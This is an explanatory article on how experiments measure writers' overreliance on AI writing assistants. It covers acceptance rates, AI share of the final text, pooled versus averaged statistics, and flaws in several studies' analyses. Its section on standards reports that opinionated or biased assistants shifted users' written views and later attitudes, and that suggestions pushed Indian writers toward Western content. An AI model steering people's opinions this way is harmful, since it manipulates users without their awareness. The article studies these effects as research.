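# How experiments measure overreliance on AI writing assistants

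## What a co-writing experiment records, and what counts as relying too much

An AI writing assistant is software that suggests text to someone who is writing. The suggestions come from a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting likely next words. Gmail completes sentences this way, Google Docs and Microsoft Word have similar features, and the Chrome and Edge browsers offer autocomplete in text boxes. Chatbots such as ChatGPT do a related job when a student pastes in a draft and asks for corrections.

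Reliance on an AI writing assistant is the extent to which a writer uses its output or work in place of their own. Overreliance is reliance beyond what serves the writer by some stated standard, and underreliance is turning down help that would have served the writer by that same standard. Researchers in human-computer interaction and in education try to measure these by having people write with an assistant and recording what they do with each suggestion. Software can easily count the accepted text to the character, but deciding whether the count is too high requires judgement, because an essay about a favourite holiday, for example, has no correct answer to compare it with.

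### One session from start to finish

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) reports an experiment whose design later researchers have reused. The researchers recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and gave each person $2.

Participants follow a link from Prolific, consent, and are randomly assigned to write with or without AI suggestions. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use an assistant probably differ from people who don't, in fluency or in how rushed they are, and comparing those two groups would mix these differences with the effect of the suggestions. Researchers take the same measurements on the texts written without suggestions, and these serve as the no-AI baseline.

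Participants in the AI condition first practise accepting and rejecting a few suggestions. Everyone then writes about a favourite food, a favourite celebrity or public figure, and a favourite festival or holiday, and finally writes an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Each of the four pieces must be at least 50 words long, and the page blocks copying and pasting. In the AI condition, when the writer stops typing for a tenth of a second, the page requests a continuation of at most ten words from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The suggestion appears in light grey at the cursor about half a second later. Pressing Tab accepts it, pressing Escape rejects it, and continuing to type makes it disappear.

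Agarwal and colleagues required writers to type at least one character after accepting a suggestion before the next one appeared, so that nobody could race through the study by pressing Tab. Unlike someone writing to a friend, a crowd worker on a flat fee has a motive to accept suggestions just to finish sooner, and this motive affects any measure of reliance taken in such a session. Halfway through, an extra task told participants to leave the box empty, to catch people who weren't reading the instructions, and nobody failed it. The questionnaire came last so that questions about nationality couldn't influence the essays.

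The researchers collect 472 essays, survey answers and an interaction log, which is a time-stamped record of key presses, suggestions shown and suggestions accepted.

Other experiments vary the writing task, the minimum required and the survey that follows. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society, then surveyed their opinions. In *CoAuthor*, Lee, Liang and Yang (2022) set a minimum of ten minutes instead of a minimum length, and their closing questionnaire covered satisfaction and whether the text felt like the writer's own. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) adapted the Indian-American design for 149 participants. Their recruitment notice described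 the study as a collection of personal stories from around the world, to discourage people from relying entirely on the suggestions.

Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, had every participant write twice about the same short story, once with an AI suggestion and once without, so that each person served as their own comparison. They excluded 7 of their 54 participants for using outside AI tools. Such use is a problem for the whole field, because a participant who is assigned to write without AI but uses ChatGPT anyway fits neither condition.

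### Three ways of offering text

Most of these studies use inline suggestions, the grey continuations at the cursor, but the amount of text in one accepted suggestion varies between studies. Agarwal and colleagues offered up to ten words, which the writer accepted all at once. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, the assistant waited for a pause of three quarters of a second, then displayed at least two sentences letter by letter, which the writer could accept one word at a time.

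Other assistants show a menu of suggestions only on request. In CoAuthor, a collection of 1,445 writing sessions by 63 people, a box opened below the cursor only when the writer pressed Tab. It offered five continuations from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and the writer picked one or closed the box. Every suggestion appeared because the writer wanted help at that moment, unlike grey text that appears after a pause. Choosing one suggestion also means passing over the other four, and it would be odd to count those four as resistance to the assistant.

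The remaining format, familiar from chatbots, is a list of revisions to approve. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave students in a data science course 20 minutes to draft a short research proposal, then showed them eight AI-generated revisions at once. Some students decided on each revision separately. Others first saw an offer to accept all, reject all or accept some, which imitated commercial assistants that end a long list by asking whether to apply everything. Tao and colleagues point out that accepting all the revisions then takes one click, while choosing among them requires evaluating and acting on each one.

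With a list, the draft exists before the assistant says anything, so researchers can compare before and after. Inline suggestions arrive in the middle of a thought. (Even the "before" is less pure than it looks: 59 of the 129 students in the study's main comparison said they had already used AI while drafting.)

### Reading a log

Here is a short invented log of someone answering the question about food with inline suggestions.

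| Time (seconds) | Event | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | Writer stops typing | My favourite food is |
| 6.8 | Suggestion appears | pizza because it is so versatile |
| 7.1 | Writer types on, suggestion vanishes | my aunt's fish curry |
| 12.4 | Suggestion appears | because it reminds me of home |
| 14.5 | Writer presses Tab | because it reminds me of home |
| 17.0 | Writer replaces a word | "home" becomes "the monsoon" |
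| 19.2 | Suggestion appears | and family gatherings |
| 20.3 | Writer presses Escape | (no text added) |

The finished sentence reads: My favourite food is my aunt's fish curry because it reminds me of the monsoon.

Several measures can be calculated from these eight lines. The writer accepted one of three suggestions, which gives the acceptance rate. The AI share is the fraction of the sentence's characters that came from the assistant and remained after the edit, about 24 of 78. Replacing "home" with "the monsoon" counts toward the modification rate. The writer implicitly dismissed the pizza suggestion by continuing to type after 0.3 seconds, hardly enough time to read it, and explicitly rejected another by pressing Escape. The 2.1 seconds before Tab and the 1.1 seconds before Escape help researchers estimate how much effort the suggestions took.

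The log doesn't show how a suggestion affected the writer's thinking, such as whether the word "pizza" made the writer think, by contrast, of a dish from home, or whether the monsoon would have come up if the assistant hadn't mentioned home. Researchers can compare groups of essays with the no-AI baseline, but this measures average effects, not what led to a particular sentence. They can also ask the writers. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) rebuilt sessions from their logs and played them back to 19 writers, who described what they had been thinking at each suggestion. The log of a single session also can't show how well the person writes a month later without help.

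### The definition from decision experiments

Writing research took the term "overreliance", along with its definition, from experiments on decision-making. In these experiments, a participant might judge whether a tweet is positive or negative, see an AI system's answer, and then give a final answer. The researchers know which answer is right. The AI's advice can be correct or incorrect, and the participant can accept or reject it, which gives four possible outcomes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments of this general kind and gives the usual definitions, in which people over-rely when they accept incorrect advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice.

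| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance on oneself |

Even in tasks like judging a tweet, the scheme can count a mistake as overreliance although the advice may have changed nothing. This happens when a participant misjudges the tweet before seeing any advice and the AI system then makes the same mistake. Ten of the 22 experiments address this by counting only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice. This requires a first answer, which people often don't have when writing. Bhat and colleagues found that people often hadn't finished working out their own ideas before they started weighing the assistant's.

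The four cells do apply to writing when someone can identify which texts contain mistakes. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), for example, participants checked AI-written plans and drafts, some of them faulty. Missing the errors in a faulty text counted as overreliance, and doubting or correcting a sound one counted as underreliance.

Most essays, emails and stories have no correct answer to judge a suggestion against. The earlier suggestion, "Pizza because it is so versatile", contains no error, but for a writer who was about to describe an aunt's fish curry, it is somebody else's sentence. Something similar happened in the Indian-American experiment, where the assistant's most common phrases included "food is pizza" and "festival is christmas". An Indian participant who took the Christmas suggestion accepted nothing false, yet Agarwal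 and colleagues count the drift of Indian essays toward American ones as a harm. It is therefore unclear which cell that acceptance belongs in.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, attribute the difficulty of measuring overreliance to features of language models. People go back and forth with a model, so there may be no single moment of decision. A passage can be partly good, and a reader may keep its topic while rejecting its facts. What counts as success also varies by task. Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, also conclude that reliance is hard to measure in student essays, which have no measure of correctness to score it against.

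Underreliance is even harder to identify, because a writer who rejects good advice about an essay may just be following their own taste. Tao and colleagues sorted their revisions into sound and flawed, but they examined students' reasoning only for the flawed ones, because whether a sound revision helps can depend on what the student is trying to write.

Ibrahim and colleagues instead define overreliance as relying on the model and not getting the outcome one wanted, whether that was a satisfactory text or correct information. This definition doesn't require a task to have a right answer, but it is too broad. A poor writer who relies on the assistant and still produces a poor letter counts as overreliant, even if the letter would have been worse without it. Their definition of underreliance avoids this problem because it applies only where relying on the model would have brought success.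 The definition of overreliance should also compare the outcome with what would have happened otherwise.

### Adoption is not yet overreliance

Welzel and Vincent are more cautious and separate adoption from overreliance. They use "adoption" neutrally, to mean incorporating AI output into one's writing, whether as wording, structure, meaning or sentiment. They reserve "overreliance" for cases where someone has shown that the adoption is harmful, and they don't claim to have shown this in their own experiment. They also couldn't have shown it under the four-cell definition, because they had checked their suggestions for accuracy beforehand. They consider adoption worrying in three situations: the writer doesn't know how far the AI has shaped the text, the adoption defeats the purpose of the task (as in an exam meant to draw out original reasoning), or the text misrepresents what the writer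 thinks. They accept that in other situations, writing that resembles good AI output may be a benefit.

The field's vocabulary blurs this distinction. Agarwal and colleagues use "AI reliance" to mean the fraction of an essay that came from suggestions, as do Gao and colleagues. This fraction measures adoption. If it falls, people took less of the assistant's text, but judging whether they were better off also requires a standard.

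Studies repeatedly use three standards for overreliance. The easiest to apply is whether writers let errors into the text. Anyone would agree that an invented reference in a research proposal is bad, and researchers can insert one deliberately and count how many participants accept it. This standard is of little use for a love letter, where few things are clearly errors.

Another is the loss of the writer's own voice or views. In a 2023 experiment, Jakesch and colleagues gave participants an assistant that argued for social media, one that argued against it, or none. The assistant's slant affected both what people wrote and the views they gave in a later survey. Chance decided which assistant each person got, so the direction of the push had nothing to do with the merits of the case. That is a reason to count the shift as overreliance rather than ordinary persuasion. *Biased AI Writing Assistants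 Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, with 2,582 participants in two experiments, also found that attitudes moved toward the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The writers interviewed by Bhat and colleagues felt in full control even while suggested ideas were steering their texts, so asking people whether they have kept their own voice is a weak test.

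The standard that matters most to teachers is loss of skill. Revising is partly a way of finding out what one thinks, and a student who approves every change skips that. Ibrahim and colleagues think this is worse than losing mental arithmetic to a calculator, for two reasons. Language models are not yet as reliable as calculators, and the judgement and critical reasoning a person may lose are also the abilities they need to check the model. Better models weaken the first reason but not the second, which they may even strengthen, since rarer errors are harder to spot.

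The same text can count as overreliance by one of these standards and not by another. If the assistant writes nearly all of the email asking for two weeks' leave, hardly anyone would mind the loss of the writer's voice, as long as the facts are right and the request to the boss is polite. But if the writer were taking a course in business English, the same email might be a wasted exercise.

Some evidence suggests that heavy use can be sensible. In the Indian-American experiment, Indian participants took an average of 180 seconds to write a piece with suggestions and 278 without, while Americans took 161 and 232. For a routine email, saving that time may be all the writer wants. Hossain and Nawmi, who built a questionnaire on reliance and gave it to 382 undergraduates, distinguish strategic reliance, where students plan their use and check the output, from dependent reliance, where they hand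 over the ideas and the argument too. In their reading of earlier studies, the drawbacks come from how people use AI rather than from use itself.

*Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found something similar among 40 software developers, though they were writing code rather than prose. Those who handed more of the work to AI generally understood their finished code less well. The exception was a cluster of fairly heavy users who understood their code well and had been using the tool to learn about unfamiliar tasks. A cut-off based only on how much work people handed to AI would have classed them as overreliant.

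Writers can also judge for themselves whether they rely too much on AI. Welzel and Vincent built an editor that shows writers, as they type, how closely their draft resembles the AI output they have consulted, and tested it with four students. One student tried to lower the resemblance, while another decided from the readings that there was room to use the AI more.

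## Acceptance rate: how many suggestions people take

The simplest number to compute from an interaction log is the acceptance rate:

acceptance rate = suggestions accepted ÷ suggestions shown

The acceptance rate is 0 when the writer accepts nothing and 1 when the writer accepts everything. In the invented log about fish curry, it was one in three, or 33%. In two experiments that used this formula, the rates were 72.3% and 12.3%, and much of the gap comes from differences in how the software offered its text.

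### What counts as one suggestion

The higher acceptance rate, 72.3% overall, comes from CoAuthor, where pressing Tab showed writers up to five continuations of at most one sentence each. Lee and colleagues counted a continuation as accepted if the writer picked it, and the whole set as dismissed if the writer closed it or kept typing. Writers requested suggestions an average of 11.8 times per session. The acceptance rate was 75.7% for stories and 67.6% for argumentative essays.

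These figures only make sense if each request counts once, however many continuations it returned. The box closes when the writer picks a continuation, so with five on offer a rate per continuation could hardly exceed 20%. Shibani, Rajalakshmi and colleagues (2023), in *Visual representation of co-authorship with GPT-3*, recounted the logs request by request and found an average of 12.5 requests and 8.9 acceptances per session, about 71%. If every continuation went into the denominator, the 72.3% would shrink to roughly 14.5%. (The true figure would be somewhat higher, because a filter removed duplicates and swear words and the box often held fewer than five.)

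The 12.3% acceptance rate comes from Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, in which 36 Indians and 29 Americans wrote with suggestions, and 24 Indians and 29 Americans wrote without them. The 65 people with suggestions wrote four texts each. In total, they saw 12,015 suggestions and accepted 1,476. On average, they saw 46 suggestions per text, or about one every four seconds.

Agarwal and colleagues' experiment triggered a suggestion whenever the writer paused for 100 milliseconds. Someone typing 40 words a minute leaves about 0.3 seconds between key presses, so ordinary typing was enough to trigger one. They chose the short delay because participants in an earlier study with a longer delay had complained about loading times. Other editors wait longer, about a second in *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), a study of gratitude writing, and typically two seconds in the editor that Bhat and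 colleagues used.

A longer wait mostly removes suggestions that would have appeared while the writer was typing, so it should raise the acceptance rate even if the writer's attitude stays the same. The effect could be large. Over two thirds of the suggestions Agarwal's participants did not accept vanished within half a second. Leaving those out of the denominator would raise the rate from 12.3% to about 31%.

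### Suggestions people asked for

Asking for a suggestion also makes a person more likely to take it. *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (2025) shows this within one tool. Small groups spent a week on a shared document with AI agents that could comment on it. People could ask an agent for help in a comment, or run a task that made it add comments throughout the text. These tasks produced 376 comments and people wrote 92, yet people accepted suggestions 136 times in threads they had started and only 16 times in threads an agent had started.

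The study gives two reasons. A reply to someone's own comment concerns the passage they are working on, whereas an agent's task can scatter comments across the document. People who felt overwhelmed also ignored some of these comments. Because one request could lead to several acceptances, dividing the 136 acceptances by the 92 requests would give an acceptance rate of 148%, so researchers have to decide what to count as a unit before calculating a rate.

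CoAuthor's writers had another reason to accept suggestions, because Lee and colleagues instructed them to collaborate with the system. The recruitment notice excluded anyone who preferred to write alone, and in a qualifying round the researchers automatically disqualified people who didn't use the suggestions. This screening removed most reluctant writers before the main sessions began.

CoAuthor's writers accepted suggestions at about six times the rate of Agarwal's participants, but a smaller share of their final text came from the assistant. GPT-3 supplied about 27% of the text in CoAuthor, whereas in Agarwal's experiment suggestions made up roughly half of the average essay by an Indian participant and 42% of the average essay by an American. CoAuthor's writers accepted most of the suggestions they requested, but they seldom requested any, and accepted about one for every 50 words of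 text. Agarwal's participants ignored most of the suggestions that appeared, but still accepted nearly six per text, and each text only had to be 50 words long.

### Pooled and averaged rates

Agarwal and colleagues also report acceptance rates by country. Indian participants accepted an average of 25% of the suggestions in a text, and Americans 19%. These figures seem incompatible with the overall rate of 12.3%, which is lower than both.

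Both calculations are correct. The 12.3% is a pooled rate, the total number of acceptances divided by the total number of suggestions. The 25% and 19% are averages of the rates for each text. An invented example with two writers shows how far apart the results can be. Nora types nearly everything herself, so suggestions keep appearing and she ignores almost all of them. Sam accepts every second suggestion and finishes quickly.

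| | Suggestions shown | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Sam | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Pooled | 90 | 9 | 10% |
| Average of the two rates | | | 27.5% |

The pooled rate is also an average, but it weights each writer by the number of suggestions they saw, so Nora counts eight times as much as Sam: (80 × 5% + 10 × 50%) ÷ 90 = 10%.

The same thing must have happened in the experiment. The average acceptance rate per text across both countries was about 22%. If the rate had been unrelated to the number of suggestions, 22% of 46 suggestions would have meant about ten acceptances per text. There were fewer than six, so the texts with the most suggestions must have had the lowest rates. One would expect this from the interface, because pauses in typing trigger suggestions. A writer who accepts ten words doesn't have to type them, so each acceptance adds to the number of accepted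 suggestions and also limits the number shown.

The average is better for questions about people, because the pooled rate mostly describes those who typed the most. But the average gives full weight to rates based on very few suggestions. Shibani and colleagues describe one CoAuthor writer who made two requests, rejected both suggestions and wrote the rest alone. That session counts as 0%, and accepting one suggestion would have made it 50%. In CoAuthor as a whole, the choice hardly matters, because the average over sessions is 72.3% and the pooled rate from the recount is about 71%.

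A single acceptance rate is therefore hard to use unless the paper says how it combined the writers' data. Someone who compared the pooled 12.3% with another experiment's average of 22% might look for a difference between the participants, even though the same data can produce both numbers.

The difference between Indians and Americans is safer to interpret, since both groups used the same software and Agarwal and colleagues computed both rates the same way. The difference is small by their own measure of effect size. They also treat each text as a separate observation in their significance test, although each person wrote four, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the reported p-value (below 0.001) suggests.

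The higher acceptance rate among Indian participants does not by itself show overreliance. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that these participants may have kept accepting suggestions beyond the point where they helped, or may have needed more suggestions to gain the same speed because the suggestions suited them less well. To compare the benefit of each suggestion, the researchers divided writing speed by the number of accepted suggestions, and the result was lower for Indian participants. But this calculation is biased against people who accept more suggestions. Part of a person's speed comes from their own typing, and dividing that part by a larger number gives a smaller result even if every suggestion helped equally. The researchers limited the comparison to texts with at most seven acceptances, which reduces the bias but does not remove it.

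### Why the rate rises as a text goes on

Participants accepted 9.2% of the suggestions they saw in the first third of a task, 12.1% in the second and 15.9% in the last. This increase has at least three possible explanations, and may not mean that people were giving in to the assistant.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the model makes better suggestions when it has more text to work from. Their logs partly support this, since the early suggestions were often useless. When Indian participants wrote about a favourite public figure, the first celebrity the model suggested never matched the one in the finished essay. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi. Once someone has typed "my aunt's fish curry", the model has something to continue. A writer who starts accepting suggestions at that point may be judging them just as strictly as before.

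Fatigue would produce the same rise in acceptance. Participants had to write 50 words before the "Next" button became active, and a counter showed how many remained, so tired participants close to the minimum might accept almost any suggestion to finish. Growing trust would also produce the rise, if a few good suggestions led people to read the later ones less carefully.

Which explanation is right matters for overreliance, because accepting more suggestions is reasonable if they have improved, but not if the writer is just tired. The figures for the thirds of a task can't show which is right, but the same logs might. The model's context starts empty with each new text, while fatigue and trust carry over. If people accepted more at the start of their fourth text than at the start of their first, context would be an unlikely cause. The order of the topics would also have to vary between participants,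 since a request for leave is more predictable than an essay about a celebrity. For now, context seems the most likely main cause because the opening suggestions were so poor, but the data don't rule out fatigue or trust.

### What pressing Tab can mean

Even with an agreed denominator, an acceptance rate counts all acceptances the same, whatever the writer's reason. The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed accepted suggestions for different reasons. Several treated a suggestion as a template to change afterwards, and one called the suggestions "more like a default". Another disagreed with the assistant's view of social media but accepted a few suggestions to see how the tool worked, already thinking about how to delete them. Some accepted text because it was well written. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they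 "weren't wrong".

Only the last of these looks much like overreliance, but all of them count equally toward the acceptance rate. People may sometimes accept a suggestion for hardly any reason. When Tao and colleagues asked students to justify their decisions in writing, some of the reasons they gave for accepting expressed only vague approval.

Writers with similar acceptance rates can use the suggestions very differently. Shibani and colleagues examined two CoAuthor sessions in which the writers accepted a suggestion in 88% (29 of 33) and 87% (26 of 30) of their requests. The first writer immediately edited ten of the suggestions and added to many others, and only 2 of the 33 sentences in the finished text came entirely from GPT-3. The second writer edited none immediately, and 22 of the 36 sentences came entirely from GPT-3. Shibani and colleagues call the first an autonomous writer with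 assistance and the second a dependent one. Across all sessions, writers accepted a suggestion without immediately changing it in 58% of requests, well below the overall acceptance rate.

Writers also accept text they were about to type. One of Bhat's interviewees recalled the assistant producing text "along the lines of what I was thinking". In Agarwal's email task, the model's most common phrases included "finds you well" and "request a two-week", which many people would write to their boss without help. Accepting these phrases saves some typing but changes almost nothing else. Researchers can't tell from the log whether a writer accepted familiar wording or a new idea, although the no-AI baseline can show how often people write such phrases on their own.

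Acceptance rate also doesn't account for the length of a suggestion. Taking three words counts the same as taking a whole sentence. In the 2023 experiment with opinionated assistants, writers could take one word at a time from a suggestion of two or more sentences, so a researcher has to decide whether taking the first four words counts as accepting it. Longer suggestions also give the writer more to disagree with. A tool that offers two words at a time could have a higher acceptance rate than one that offers paragraphs and still contribute far less to the text.

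Acceptance rate is calculated only from suggestions that appear, so it can miss people who resist the assistant by keeping suggestions from appearing. One of Bhat's interviewees disliked the interruptions and tried to type too fast for the assistant to make a suggestion. If this works, the log contains fewer suggestions and no refusals. Someone who was actively avoiding the assistant could then have a high acceptance rate after accepting a few suggestions at unavoidable pauses.

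The acceptance rate also depends on how good the suggestions are. CoAuthor used GPT-3 and Agarwal and colleagues used GPT-4o, a much stronger model, so even with identical interfaces their results would reflect the models as well as the writers. Hwang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *It was 80% me, 20% AI*, came closer to isolating the effect of suggestion quality. They put GPT-4 into CoAuthor's interface and had 19 professional writers each write two passages of about 200 words, one with a sample of the writer's own work for the model to imitate and one without. The order was random, and the writers learned the difference only afterwards.

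Most of the writers preferred the personalised version, but their acceptance rates did not differ significantly between the two versions (p = 0.79). With so few writers, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a difference of ten percentage points either way. One writer accepted 67% of the personalised suggestions and 41% of the generic ones, and another accepted 71% and 20%. Since the average barely differed, others must have accepted a larger share of the generic suggestions. The second writer's rate differed more than threefold within one sitting, which makes it hard to treat an acceptance rate as a trait of the person.

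Researchers need a separate judgement of which suggestions deserved acceptance to tell whether a writer is easily satisfied or the assistant is good. *MindCopilot* (2026) proposes a way to produce such judgements, the Hierarchical Acceptance Rate. Annotators see the text so far, the model's continuation and a reference continuation, and use a checklist to decide whether a writer should accept the model's continuation. The rate describes the model's suggestions rather than anyone's behaviour, but a researcher could compare it with the log of what a writer accepted. If annotators would accept 20% of the suggestions and the writer accepted 60%, the writer took many that the annotators would have rejected. In a personal essay, the writer is still free to disagree with the annotators about what belongs.

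## AI share: how much of the final text came from the assistant

Unlike the acceptance rate, AI share takes account of how long the accepted suggestions were and whether they survived editing, because it starts from the finished text:

AI share = characters from accepted suggestions ÷ all characters in the text

AI share is 0 for a text the writer typed alone and 1 for a text made up entirely of the assistant's suggestions. The amount of text that came from the assistant is hard to measure because writers edit the suggestions they accept, and a program has to calculate how much of an edited sentence still counts as the assistant's.

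### Tracing characters into the finished text

Agarwal and colleagues measured AI share using the longest common subsequence, and Gao and colleagues adopted the method. A subsequence is what remains of a text after deleting some characters without reordering the rest, so "hoe" is a subsequence of "home". For each accepted suggestion, the method finds the longest subsequence shared by the suggestion and the passage it turned into. Those characters count as the assistant's and everything else as the writer's.

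In the invented log about fish curry, the writer accepted "because it reminds me of home", which has 29 characters including spaces, and then replaced "home" with "the monsoon". The first 25 characters, up to the space after "of", are unchanged. The program also matches two more characters, because "the" contains the "h" and the "e" of "home" in the same order, so it attributes 27 of the sentence's 78 characters, or 35%, to the assistant. The table shows what would have happened if the writer had treated the suggestion differently.

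| What the writer did with the suggestion | Words after "fish curry" | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and kept it | because it reminds me of home | 29 of 71 (41%) |
| Accepted it and replaced "home" | because it reminds me of the monsoon | 27 of 78 (35%) |
| Accepted it and reworded it | since it takes me back to my childhood | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Typed on, then put the idea in other words | since it takes me back to my childhood | 0 of 80 (0%) |

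The sentence about childhood scores 20% if the writer pressed Tab to accept the suggestion and then edited it, but 0% if the writer typed the same sentence without pressing Tab. The 20% consists of shared spaces, the words "it" and "me", and some stray letters. Without an acceptance, a paraphrase counts entirely as the writer's own, even if the idea came from the suggestion. Retyping the suggestion word for word would also score 0%, because the log would contain no acceptance.

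Agarwal and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound because a change in the middle of a suggestion may cause the method to miss text that remained. This would be true of a different algorithm, the longest common substring, which keeps only the longest unbroken run of characters. If the writer had inserted a word to make "because it always reminds me of home", a subsequence would skip the new word and keep all 29 characters of the suggestion, while a substring would keep only the 19 after "always". A subsequence can also overcount, as it did with the "h" and the "e". The overcount is small if the program compares the suggestion only with the passage where it was inserted, but a program that searched the whole essay could find most of the letters of a deleted suggestion scattered through other sentences.

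Other researchers count words or pieces of words instead of characters. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) reports the fraction of the final draft that came from accepted suggestions, and warns that this misses retyped and paraphrased ideas. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) uses two measures that don't depend on accepted suggestions. One looks for runs of words in the final text that also appear in the AI's output, so it catches retyping. The other compares passages by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, so it can catch paraphrases. This second measure excludes passages that match the writer's own instructions to the AI, so that the AI isn't credited with the writer's ideas.

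### High acceptance, low share

Writers in CoAuthor accepted suggestions at a high rate but seldom requested them, so they typed 72.6% of the final text themselves. The assistant's share was about 27% in both stories and argumentative essays, although story writers accepted suggestions noticeably more often.

Lee and colleagues caution against judging an assistant's contribution by the amount of text it supplied. In the stories, 13% of accepted suggestions introduced a new name, such as a character or a place, and writers later reused about one in five of these names. In one story, a suggestion introduced a specialist called Dr. John, and the writer then built the plot around his upcoming vacation. AI share includes the sentence that introduces the doctor, but not the writer's later sentences that depend on him.

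Agarwal and colleagues found that people accepted a low proportion of suggestions, but the AI's share of the final text still averaged 0.53 for Indian participants and 0.42 for Americans, largely because inline suggestions appear so often.

The AI share also depends on the size of each suggestion. In *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication*, Fu, Newman and colleagues (2023) asked 120 people to act as a legislator's staff and each answer three letters from constituents. Forty wrote alone, 40 could request sentences from GPT-3, and 40 could request a complete draft. Suggestions supplied 50.6% of the final text for people with sentence suggestions and 75.8% for people with complete drafts. In the 120 replies written with drafts available, participants sent the draft unchanged 31 times and deleted it all and started again only twice.

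These shares partly reflect where the writer starts. A writer who is offered sentence suggestions starts with an empty page and an AI share of 0, which rises only if they accept suggestions, while a writer who is given a complete draft starts at 1 and has to edit the draft to lower the share. If both do nothing, their shares stay at opposite extremes, even if they have the same opinion of the assistant.

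People who wrote with complete drafts had an AI share of 75.8% and finished all three replies in 8.5 minutes on average, compared with 16.4 minutes for those who wrote alone. Another 1,000 people then rated how helpful and reasonable the replies were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Replies written with drafts averaged 0.69, higher than replies people had written alone (0.57) and GPT-3's unedited drafts (0.62). From the recipient's point of view, the group with the higher AI share did better. The result could look different if the goal were to keep one's own voice, because participants with complete drafts felt they had played less of a part in writing the emails.

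### Showing writers the assistant's "values"

Gao and colleagues tested whether people would use less of the assistant's text if they first saw a description of its values. They asked GPT-4o fifteen questions from the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire about beliefs, at least ten times each and drew its typical answers as bar charts. For example, the charts showed that GPT-4o rated family, friends and work as very important and politics as not important at all.

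The 149 participants, 73 in India and 76 in the United States, each wrote two short texts with inline suggestions. One group saw no charts, and another saw them just before writing. A third group answered the same questions about themselves before seeing the charts, and a fourth answered the questions and then saw their own answers beside the AI's. Gao and colleagues expected this comparison to reduce AI share the most.

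| Condition | People | AI share | Acceptance rate | Modification rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charts | 40 | 0.364 | 0.087 | 0.114 |
| Charts only | 39 | 0.238 | 0.077 | 0.048 |
| Own answers, then charts | 34 | 0.297 | 0.065 | 0.042 |
| Own answers beside the AI's | 36 | 0.322 | 0.065 | 0.068 |

The direct comparison reduced AI share the least. Only the group that saw the charts alone had a significantly lower share than the group without charts (0.238 against 0.364, about a third lower). The average reduction of 20% given in the abstract includes two groups whose smaller drops could easily be due to chance. AI share did not differ significantly in a test across all four groups (p = 0.127).

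Acceptance rates did not differ significantly in any comparison. AI share can still fall when the acceptance rate hardly changes, for instance if people accept shorter suggestions, delete more of them afterwards, or add more sentences of their own.

Among Americans, the acceptance rate and the AI share even moved in opposite directions. The acceptance rate was 0.045 without charts, 0.057 with charts only, and 0.055 for people who had answered the questions first. The corresponding AI shares were 0.219, 0.113 and 0.195. Gao and colleagues take this to mean that Americans accepted more suggestions but also added more of their own words.

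The rise in acceptance probably doesn't need this explanation, because it could come from a single essay. The 38 American essays in the charts-only group had a mean acceptance rate of 0.057 and a standard deviation of 0.170. With a mean that low, the standard deviation could be that high only if at least one essay had a rate above 0.5. Without that essay, the mean would be about 0.044, no higher than without charts. The drop in share among Americans is also uncertain. The paper reports a 48.1% reduction with a confidence interval less than two percentage points wide, but a rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations gives a margin of nearly 40 points on either side.

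Whether the lower share was good for the writers depends on what they wanted from their texts. In the charts-only group, 60% of responses included personal details or stories, compared with 39% in the group without charts. Gao and colleagues also compared the essays' embeddings and found that the charts-only essays were less similar to one another. But a lower AI share didn't always come with more distinctive essays. The two groups that answered the questions first had a slightly lower average share than the group without charts, yet their essays were more similar to one another.

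Without charts, Gao and colleagues' Indian participants had an AI share of 0.51, close to the 0.53 in the earlier Indian-American experiment. The American participants' share was 0.22, about half the earlier 0.42. Both studies used GPT-4o, suggestions of up to ten words and similar topics. Gao and colleagues told participants to use their own words, which might have lowered the share, but it is unclear why this would have affected only the Americans.

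### Two essays by the same person

The significant result in Gao and colleagues' experiment also depends on how they counted their data. They compared groups with t-tests, which assume that every observation is independent. The test of AI share has 156 degrees of freedom, and a t-test comparing two groups can have at most two fewer degrees of freedom than observations. The 79 participants in the two groups would allow at most 77, but the 158 essays they wrote allow exactly 156. The test must therefore have treated each essay as if a different person had written it.

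Someone who constantly presses Tab to accept suggestions in an essay about food will probably also do so in an email to the boss. The second text therefore provides less new information than a text by another person would, and a test that treats the two texts as independent overstates how certain the result is. With two texts per person, the correct standard error is √(1 + r) times as large, where r is the correlation between the AI shares of a person's two texts.

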